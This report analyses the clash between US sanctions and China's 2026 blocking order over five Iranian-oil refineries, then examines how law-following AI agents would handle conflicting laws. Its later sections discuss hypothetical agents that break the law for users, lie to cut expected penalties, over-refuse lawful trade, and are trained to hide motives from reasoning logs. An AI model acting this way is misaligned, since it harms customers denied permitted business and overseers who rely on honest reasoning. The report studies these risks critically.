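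The order of 2 May raised the legal risk in China for anyone with business there, above all the banks. Hengli's parent company had planned to arrange 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of credit for the group that year. Fortune reports that its lenders were scrambling to understand the order and asked the banking regulator for guidance. Dai Menghao, a sanctions lawyer in Shanghai, said in CNA's *Caught in the crosshairs* that Chinese banks used to close a sanctioned customer's accounts, freeze its dollar accounts and sometimes demand early repayment of loans, but would now be more cautious. He also expected companies to stop mentioning sanctions when they ended a relationship and to cite commercial risk or internal policy instead. Some multinationals had begun to separate their Chinese data, staff records and systems from the rest of the group, so that each part would be exposed to penalties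 from only one government.

All of this evidence dates from the first days after the order, and most of it comes from lawyers and consultants. No bank has published what it did with the refineries' accounts. China was still receiving more than 80 percent of Iran's oil shipments in late August, according to Fortune (2026), but that share is a poor guide to volumes while the US Navy is blockading Iranian ports.

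The second prediction was much less accurate, because both governments held back where escalation would have hurt them. On 11 May the Treasury repeated its threat against foreign banks connected with the teapot refineries, but the twelve people and companies it designated that day were Iranian officials and trading firms in Hong Kong, Dubai, Sharjah and Oman (i24NEWS's *'Economic Fury'*). After Trump visited Beijing, reports that he might lift the refinery sanctions would have lowered the expected American penalty at once, without any change in the law, and given a bank about to close Hengli's account a reason to wait. But all five refineries were still on the sanctions list in late June.

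Operation Economic Outcast followed the same pattern. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 24 August that Chinese banks "will be targeted" if they helped turn Iranian oil into money (Arise News), and promised to sanction a major financial institution by the end of the week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the week's measures fell well short of that. They hit dozens of small firms in China and Hong Kong and avoided the large Chinese banks. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called such listings meaningless because new companies can replace the old ones faster than the Treasury can list them (Business Standard, *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions*).

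Washington did punish banks that autumn, but in countries less able to retaliate. The National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions* lists nine financial-sector designations in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Lebanon, Russia and Iran by early October. It also reports a proposal to close the American correspondent accounts of the Emirati business of Egypt's Banque Misr. An Iraqi and a Cuban bank followed later that month. Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks* describes the measures of 23 November, which targeted more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and their staff.

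Beijing was also restrained. It issued no second prohibition order, announced no fine under the first, and kept the broader Order 835 out of the dispute over the refineries. Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026) interprets this as leaving room to escalate later. A large Chinese bank that quietly kept a refinery's account in yuan may have done enough to satisfy both governments, since neither seemed eager to look for such accounts.

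Washington had been reluctant to sanction large Chinese banks long before May 2026, so the Chinese order may not be what protected them. Washington's April letters were warnings too. In late August it had another reason to avoid a clash, because Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September (RFE/RL).

### Are blocking laws only bargaining signals?

On a rival view, governments pass blocking laws to show a government they are negotiating with that they will not accept its sanctions, rather than to change what companies do. MOFCOM issued its order twelve days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Yan Xing, a researcher in Guangzhou, told CNA that showing a red line before talks begin works better than fighting for principles once they have started.

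The EU's experience partly supports this view. The 1996 Blocking Statute was barely enforced, but within two years Washington had granted waivers and suspensions. If the aim was a truce, the statute may have helped, although the EU was also pursuing a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In 2018 the EU sent much the same signal by updating the statute's annex, and the Trump administration ignored it. By then European companies were already leaving Iran, so Washington could see that the statute would do it little harm.

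This suggests that the two functions are hard to separate, because a signal is more convincing when companies act on it. The Chinese order may be a stronger signal than the European update because banks in China have more reason to obey it. Ji Wenhua, a law professor who has advised MOFCOM, wrote that the order's central objective was to cancel the legal effect of the sanctions inside China, which would make it a rule meant to govern conduct. His view deserves some weight, but he was writing in the state press, where an adviser was unlikely to call his government's order a bargaining chip.

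A company that treats the order as only a signal could lose money in court. MOFCOM can decide not to fine anyone while talks with Washington are going well, but a refinery whose bank has dropped it can still sue, and the judge will apply the order as written.

### What the Anti-Coercion Instrument adds

While the Blocking Statute tries to deter European companies from obeying Washington, the EU's newer Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate if Washington carries out the threat. The prospect of retaliation should lower *p*.

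The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular decision. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months. The Council, which represents the member states, then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether the measures are coercion. It decides by qualified majority, so no single government can veto the finding. If negotiations fail, the EU can respond with tariffs or with limits on services, investment, public contracts, intellectual property rights or access to its financial markets. The EU had not used the instrument by early 2026.

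Many secondary sanctions may not meet the definition. When Washington threatens a telephone company over an Iranian customer, it wants the company to change its conduct, and the EU does not have to decide anything. Arguably the real aim is to defeat the EU's policy on Iran, but the Commission would have to prove that. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court fit better, because Washington has given member states 180 days to make progress on its concerns, which comes close to demanding a decision from them.

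The procedure would be slow even in that case. If the Commission had opened an investigation on 9 October 2026, the day the United States sanctioned the Court, and the Commission and the Council had both taken all the time they are allowed, the Council would have decided between 6 and 20 April 2027. The licence expires on 7 April, and the EU would still have to negotiate before it could retaliate.

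Critics doubt that the EU would ever go that far. Tehran Bureau argues that the instrument has the same weakness as the Blocking Statute, because European governments put undisturbed access to foreign markets first. *The Export of Sanction Policies* also finds that payment channels, blocking laws and countermeasures often have limited success. Under the Blocking Statute, the bank that keeps the Court's account carries the American risk alone. But if the EU retaliated with tariffs and Washington responded in kind, carmakers and wine growers with no connection to the Court would bear part of the cost of defending it. The threat would be credible only if their governments agreed to that in advance.

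## What an AI agent built to obey the law does under both commands

Most companies caught between two laws have obeyed the one that could cost them more. Some managers obey a law simply because it is the law, and developers could build AI agents to do the same. (An AI agent carries out computer tasks, such as negotiating and signing a contract, with little supervision.) A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even from its own user. That rule is harder to apply to the five Chinese refineries, because refusing to deal with them can itself be illegal.

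### Loyal only within the law

In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues contrast two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following agent does what its user wants but refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that helps its user and the risk seems worth taking. It may obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police, but only when that serves its user. Some people would prefer a henchman because legal limits stop them from getting some of what they want.

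The article focuses mainly on governments. In one scenario, a president orders military AI agents to kill an election rival. Human officers might have refused, but the agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Lawsuits are a weak deterrent because immunity rules often protect officials, so O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to show that an agent is law-following before using it in sensitive work. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

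Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines usually assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and reason about them. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025.

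The agents would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes risk breaking the law. Sanctions law may fall outside this core, although a wilful breach of American sanctions is a crime. But few companies would let an agent sign foreign contracts if it ignored sanctions, so a commercial agent would probably have to follow them too.

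### How software could have a legal duty

The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* concedes that telling AIs to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows to follow it. The institute employs several of the article's authors, including O'Keefe.

Their solution is to make the agent a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have any rights. They compare it to a knife that could tell when someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade. The law could reasonably require such a knife to retract. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted can owe tax.

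Participants at the 2025 workshop, which the institute hosted in Cambridge, raised two opposite objections to giving agents legal duties. Some feared that these duties would distract from the responsibility of the companies that build the agents. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users should also have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Others thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, because a court could not fairly decide whether an agent broke the law unless the agent had some way to defend itself and appeal. The Lawfare proceedings accept this point but leave open which rights an agent would need.

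A simpler approach is to treat an agent's act as illegal if it would be illegal for a human. The Institute for Law & AI doubts this will work for long, because agents may soon copy themselves or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a judge can hardly ask whether a human who did either would have broken the law.

Sanctions law makes this approach difficult to apply even to an ordinary sale. An American who signs a contract with Hengli, the largest of the five refineries, breaks American law, but a Chinese colleague who signs it with payment in renminbi may not. An agent has no nationality, so the answer depends on which nationality the imagined human is given.

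If agents had duties of their own, legislators would still have to decide which agents count as American. They could go by the developer, the company using the agent or the location of the server. A supplier that removes every American from a deal with Hengli may still be using a model that an American company runs in Virginia, and even under current law, OFAC could argue that the American company is taking part in the sale.

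### Which state's law?

O'Keefe and colleagues do not resolve this question. To simplify the analysis, they assume that everything in their two scenarios happens within American jurisdiction. Their ten open questions include which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, but not which state's laws count or what to do when two states disagree. The Lawfare proceedings do not address the conflict either, noting only that tests of legal AI often depend on the jurisdiction, so a model with top scores on tests of American law might still overlook a Chinese prohibition order.

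The omission matters less for the government agents that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about most, because a government body would expect its agent to follow its own country's law. The problem arises mainly for commercial agents that work across borders.

Their suggestion that an agent could predict a court's ruling when the law is unclear also becomes harder to apply. For the refineries, a New York court would probably find the dollar sale illegal, and a Shanghai court would probably find the refusal illegal. The agent could predict both rulings correctly and still not know what to do.

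The conflict also weakens part of the case for law-following AI. Its supporters prefer to limit agents by law rather than by moral principles, partly because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about them. But a supplier in Dalian has no vote in Congress, China's legislature is not democratically elected, and no court has authority over both governments. Law still has the advantages of being public and fairly precise, since both states publish their rules and write them in some detail.

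AI developers have already told their models to obey the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues quote two examples. In its 2023 principles for its Claude models, Anthropic asked for the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal" activity. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI required them to comply with "applicable laws" and not to take illegal actions directly. Both companies have since revised these documents. Neither passage specifies whose laws apply, and the Chinese order exists because Washington and Beijing disagree on that question.

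### Six rules for one contract

The German chemicals group's subsidiary in Dalian can serve as a test case. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, not a finding by O'Keefe and colleagues or their critics, and its figures are invented.

Suppose the subsidiary uses an AI agent to negotiate and sign its sales contracts. The subsidiary's contract to sell water-treatment chemicals to Hengli expires on 31 December 2026. The American sales director tells the agent to renew it on the same terms, with payment in dollars. Hengli has always paid on time and would accept a contract in renminbi, so the subsidiary has no commercial reason to refuse.

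| Rule | What the agent does | Law it breaks | What the rule encourages a state to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every applicable law | Renews in renminbi with no US person involved | None, but OFAC may designate the subsidiary | Claim that its laws apply more widely |
| Refuse whenever any law forbids the act | Refuses to renew | The Chinese order | Forbid more |
| Follow the law of the place of action | Renews in dollars, if the place is Dalian | American sanctions | Treat more events as happening on its territory |
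| Follow the deployer's home law | Renews in dollars, if the deployer is the subsidiary | American sanctions | Control foreign business through parent companies |
| Follow the heavier expected penalty | Renews or refuses, depending on the penalties | The law with the lighter expected penalty | Raise its penalties |
| Stop, disclose the conflict and hand over the decision | Signs nothing and alerts people who can seek permission | None at first, but the Chinese order if the contract lapses because of the sanctions | Offer permission quickly |

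*Obeying every applicable law* gives the best result here, because one lawful course is still open. The agent would propose using renminbi and take its instructions from a Chinese colleague instead of the sales director. Under this rule, it may go ahead despite the threat of designation, but it should warn the company first, because a designation could cost far more than the contract is worth.

The rule doesn't cover cases where no option is lawful under both laws. If the contract had a year left, Hengli insisted on dollars and OFAC refused a licence, the agent could not obey both. A state could also create this conflict deliberately. If Washington forbade foreigners to sell to Hengli in any currency, the renminbi contract would become illegal too. The developer would then have to decide whether such a law is "applicable" to a Chinese company, and many governments would say it isn't.

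An agent built to refuse whenever any law forbids an act cannot follow that rule when a law also forbids the refusal, unless its developer does not count refusing as an act. A ban would then always override a duty to trade, so the agent would comply with American sanctions whatever a blocking statute required. The Chinese government could respond only with a ban of its own, perhaps on using such agents in China.

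*Following the law of the place of action* relies on territory, one of the two undisputed grounds of jurisdiction. But it is unclear where an agent acts. The subsidiary delivers the chemicals in Dalian, the dollars pass through New York, and the model may run on a server in Frankfurt. If the place of action is where the server is, the company can choose which law applies by moving the agent to another data centre. If it is where the payment clears, American law governs the sale and the agent refuses it. Each government would have reason to define the place of action in its own favour, as Washington already does with dollar payments.

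*Following the deployer's home law* relies on nationality, the other undisputed ground. Companies can apply this rule easily, but it treats similar companies differently. An agent working for a German-owned supplier would renew, whether the deployer is the subsidiary or its parent, because EU law probably allows the sale. If the parent were in Ohio and counted as the deployer, the agent would refuse and break the Chinese order. Hengli could get opposite answers from two neighboring suppliers. The rule also rewards governments for giving orders to parent companies, as the US Treasury did in the 1960s.

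*Obeying whichever command carries the heavier expected penalty* automates the calculation that many companies already make. An agent that follows this rule is a henchman, because it considers only the penalties for breaking the law.

Such an agent also has a reason to lie. Suppose renewing in dollars carries an expected American penalty of €10 million and refusing carries an expected Chinese penalty of €12 million, so the agent renews. If a false explanation would halve the chance of the Chinese penalty, the expected penalty for refusing would fall to €6 million, and the agent would refuse and give the false explanation.

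*Stopping and handing over the decision* fits the suggestion by O'Keefe and colleagues that agents could consult lawyers in hard cases. It also gives the choice to people who can change the legal position by asking OFAC for a licence or MOFCOM for an exemption. The agent should not send the applications itself, because asking OFAC for a licence can breach EU law. It should alert the legal department rather than the sales director, who is a US person and should take no part in a deal with Hengli.

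It also matters when the agent raises the conflict, because MOFCOM may take more than 30 days to answer. The company has 91 days before the contract expires if the agent raises it on 1 October, but only 11 if the agent waits until 20 December. If the contract were still running, the agent would have to continue any deliveries that both laws allow while the lawyers worked.

This rule gives governments a reason to answer applications quickly, since an early exemption may settle the matter before the other government replies. Governments still have an incentive to raise penalties, because the managers who take over may choose the breach with the lower penalty. The managers may also tell the agent to write to Hengli refusing the contract because of the sanctions. A law-following agent should decline to send that letter, but the contract will lapse anyway if nobody else acts.

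The best design is probably an agent that first looks for a course that is lawful under both states' laws. If it finds none, or if the only lawful course could lead to a designation, it alerts people early and tells them what will happen if nobody decides. These alerts would slow business down, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent that needed a lawyer for every legal question would lose much of its value. Handing cases about five named refineries to people would cause little delay, but the AFSL could raise the same problem for many other Chinese companies on American lists.

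### Why refusing is not neutral

Refusing a request that may be illegal can itself cause harm, though developers often treat refusal as the safe choice. In one example from the Lawfare proceedings, an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and may endanger the soldiers who depend on it. The proceedings also mention "overrefusal", in which a model turns down harmless requests and becomes less useful without becoming any safer.

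An agent that screens out every name on the SDN list would breach the Chinese order. According to Chambers, the order covers the refineries' inclusion on that list as well as the asset freezes and transaction bans. Doing nothing is no safer, because the contract ends on 31 December even if the agent sends no letter.

The effect grows with the number of companies that use the same model, whereas an overcautious compliance officer affects only one company. If 200 of Hengli's suppliers used agents that refused any sale that any law forbade, Hengli could lose all 200 as their dollar contracts came up for renewal, even though no supplier had decided to support American policy. The developer's choice of that rule would isolate the refinery more than most OFAC announcements do.

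Agents could also apply the law more strictly than the governments that made it. The workshop discussed this as "perfect enforcement", and the Lawfare proceedings note that people often resent it even when they support the law, as with traffic rules. The US and China have both enforced their rules on the refineries with restraint, but an agent following a strict rule would not take that restraint into account.

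O'Keefe and colleagues foresee a similar danger within the United States, where one judge's mistaken ruling could change how every law-following agent behaves. They suggest having panels of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first. These panels could not check an official in Washington or Beijing who changes the behaviour of thousands of agents by adding a name to a list.

### The log can prove the motive

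Judges in Germany have had to infer a company's motive from circumstances such as timing, but an AI agent may put its motive in writing. Many models produce a "chain of thought", a series of written reasoning steps, before they answer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could treat this text as evidence of what an agent knew and intended, much like a person's written account of what he was doing and why.

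The subsidiary's log might contain the line "Hengli is on the SDN list, so decline". If a Chinese court obtained the log, Hengli would need little other evidence of the subsidiary's motive. The absence of such a line would help the subsidiary much less than its presence would help Hengli, because researchers do not know how accurately a model's logged reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answer. O'Keefe and colleagues advise caution about concluding that an agent did nothing wrong because its log shows no wrongdoing.

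They also suggest that the law could treat an agent as knowing anything someone gives it while it is working. This would matter for secondary sanctions on banks, which depend partly on what the bank knew. A bank whose agent had been given the whole SDN list would struggle to claim that it did not recognise a customer's name.

The company could also test whether the sanctions were the agent's real reason for refusing by running it again on the same file with Hengli's listing removed, which nobody can do with a manager. If the agent refuses in 96 of 100 runs with the listing and in 3 of 100 without it, the sanctions were almost certainly the reason. If Hengli were 90 days late with its payments and the agent refused about equally often with and without the listing, the company would have good evidence of an independent commercial reason.

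This test is only a suggestion, and to run it the company would need the same version of the model and all the information the agent had at the time. The listing may also have left other traces in the file, such as cancelled orders or a warning from a bank. Before selling an agent, developers could run a similar experiment to see how its decisions and stated reasons change when they give it the contract with only the American ban, only the Chinese order, both or neither.

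If the company had the agent blame late payment instead, the refusal would still be illegal, and the company would also have deceived its customer. If the true reason remained in the log, the log would contradict the letter in court.

The agent could refuse without giving a reason. That would be honest as long as it did not mislead anyone, but it would still breach the Chinese order if the agent refused because of the sanctions.

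Training agents to write only acceptable reasons in their logs would be worse. A model that learns to leave sanctions out of its stated reasons may learn to leave out other things too. Safety researchers hope to detect dangerous behaviour by monitoring the same kind of text, so the company would reduce its legal exposure but make its agent harder to supervise.

### A conflict over AI chips

Washington and Beijing have also given conflicting signals about the hardware that agents run on. On 13 May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. BIS said the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology in breach of those controls. American law forbids anyone to use such goods knowing of the breach. According to Li (2025), BIS addressed the guidance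 to people and companies inside and outside the United States and warned of penalties including imprisonment and the loss of export privileges.

The bureau at first said in a press release that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports that the bureau later removed those words but kept the guidance. A company that read only the revised press release might have thought Washington had backed down.

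China first responded on 15 May, when MOFCOM accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised to defend Chinese companies, Reuters reported. On 21 May it warned that applying the American measures, or helping to apply them, could breach the AFSL. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* connects the warning to Article 12, which applies even without a prohibition order.

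English versions of the warning differ in strength. The state media report *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) says that anyone who helps enforce the restrictions "will risk violating" Chinese law. The South China Morning Post reported more firmly that they would face legal consequences. An agent that relied on one translation could mistake a warning about a possible breach for a definite finding, so it should read the Chinese text.

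Later in 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation into whether American measures on Chinese chips were discriminatory. A finding of discrimination would make it easier to argue that Article 12 applies. The American guidance was still in force in late May 2025, but the two governments have negotiated over chips since then. Anyone deciding today, including an agent, should check the bureau's current text and the ministry's latest position. An agent should not rely on its training data, which may predate a change.

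Suppose the Dalian subsidiary rents computing power from a Chinese company that uses Ascend chips. If the subsidiary keeps renting, it risks an American penalty under the guidance. If it stops because of the guidance, the Chinese company could sue it under Article 12, and the Hikvision judgment suggests that fear of American measures would be no excuse. The subsidiary can satisfy both laws by switching providers if it has a genuine reason unrelated to the guidance, such as a cheaper or faster service elsewhere.

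The subsidiary's agent may be running on those chips. All its reasoning would then use hardware covered by the American guidance, including its reasoning about how to refuse. If it must refuse whatever any law forbids, it would have to shut down, and shutting down because of the guidance could breach Chinese law. The agent may not have information about which chips it is running on, so the people who choose its hosting have to deal with this conflict before they switch it on.
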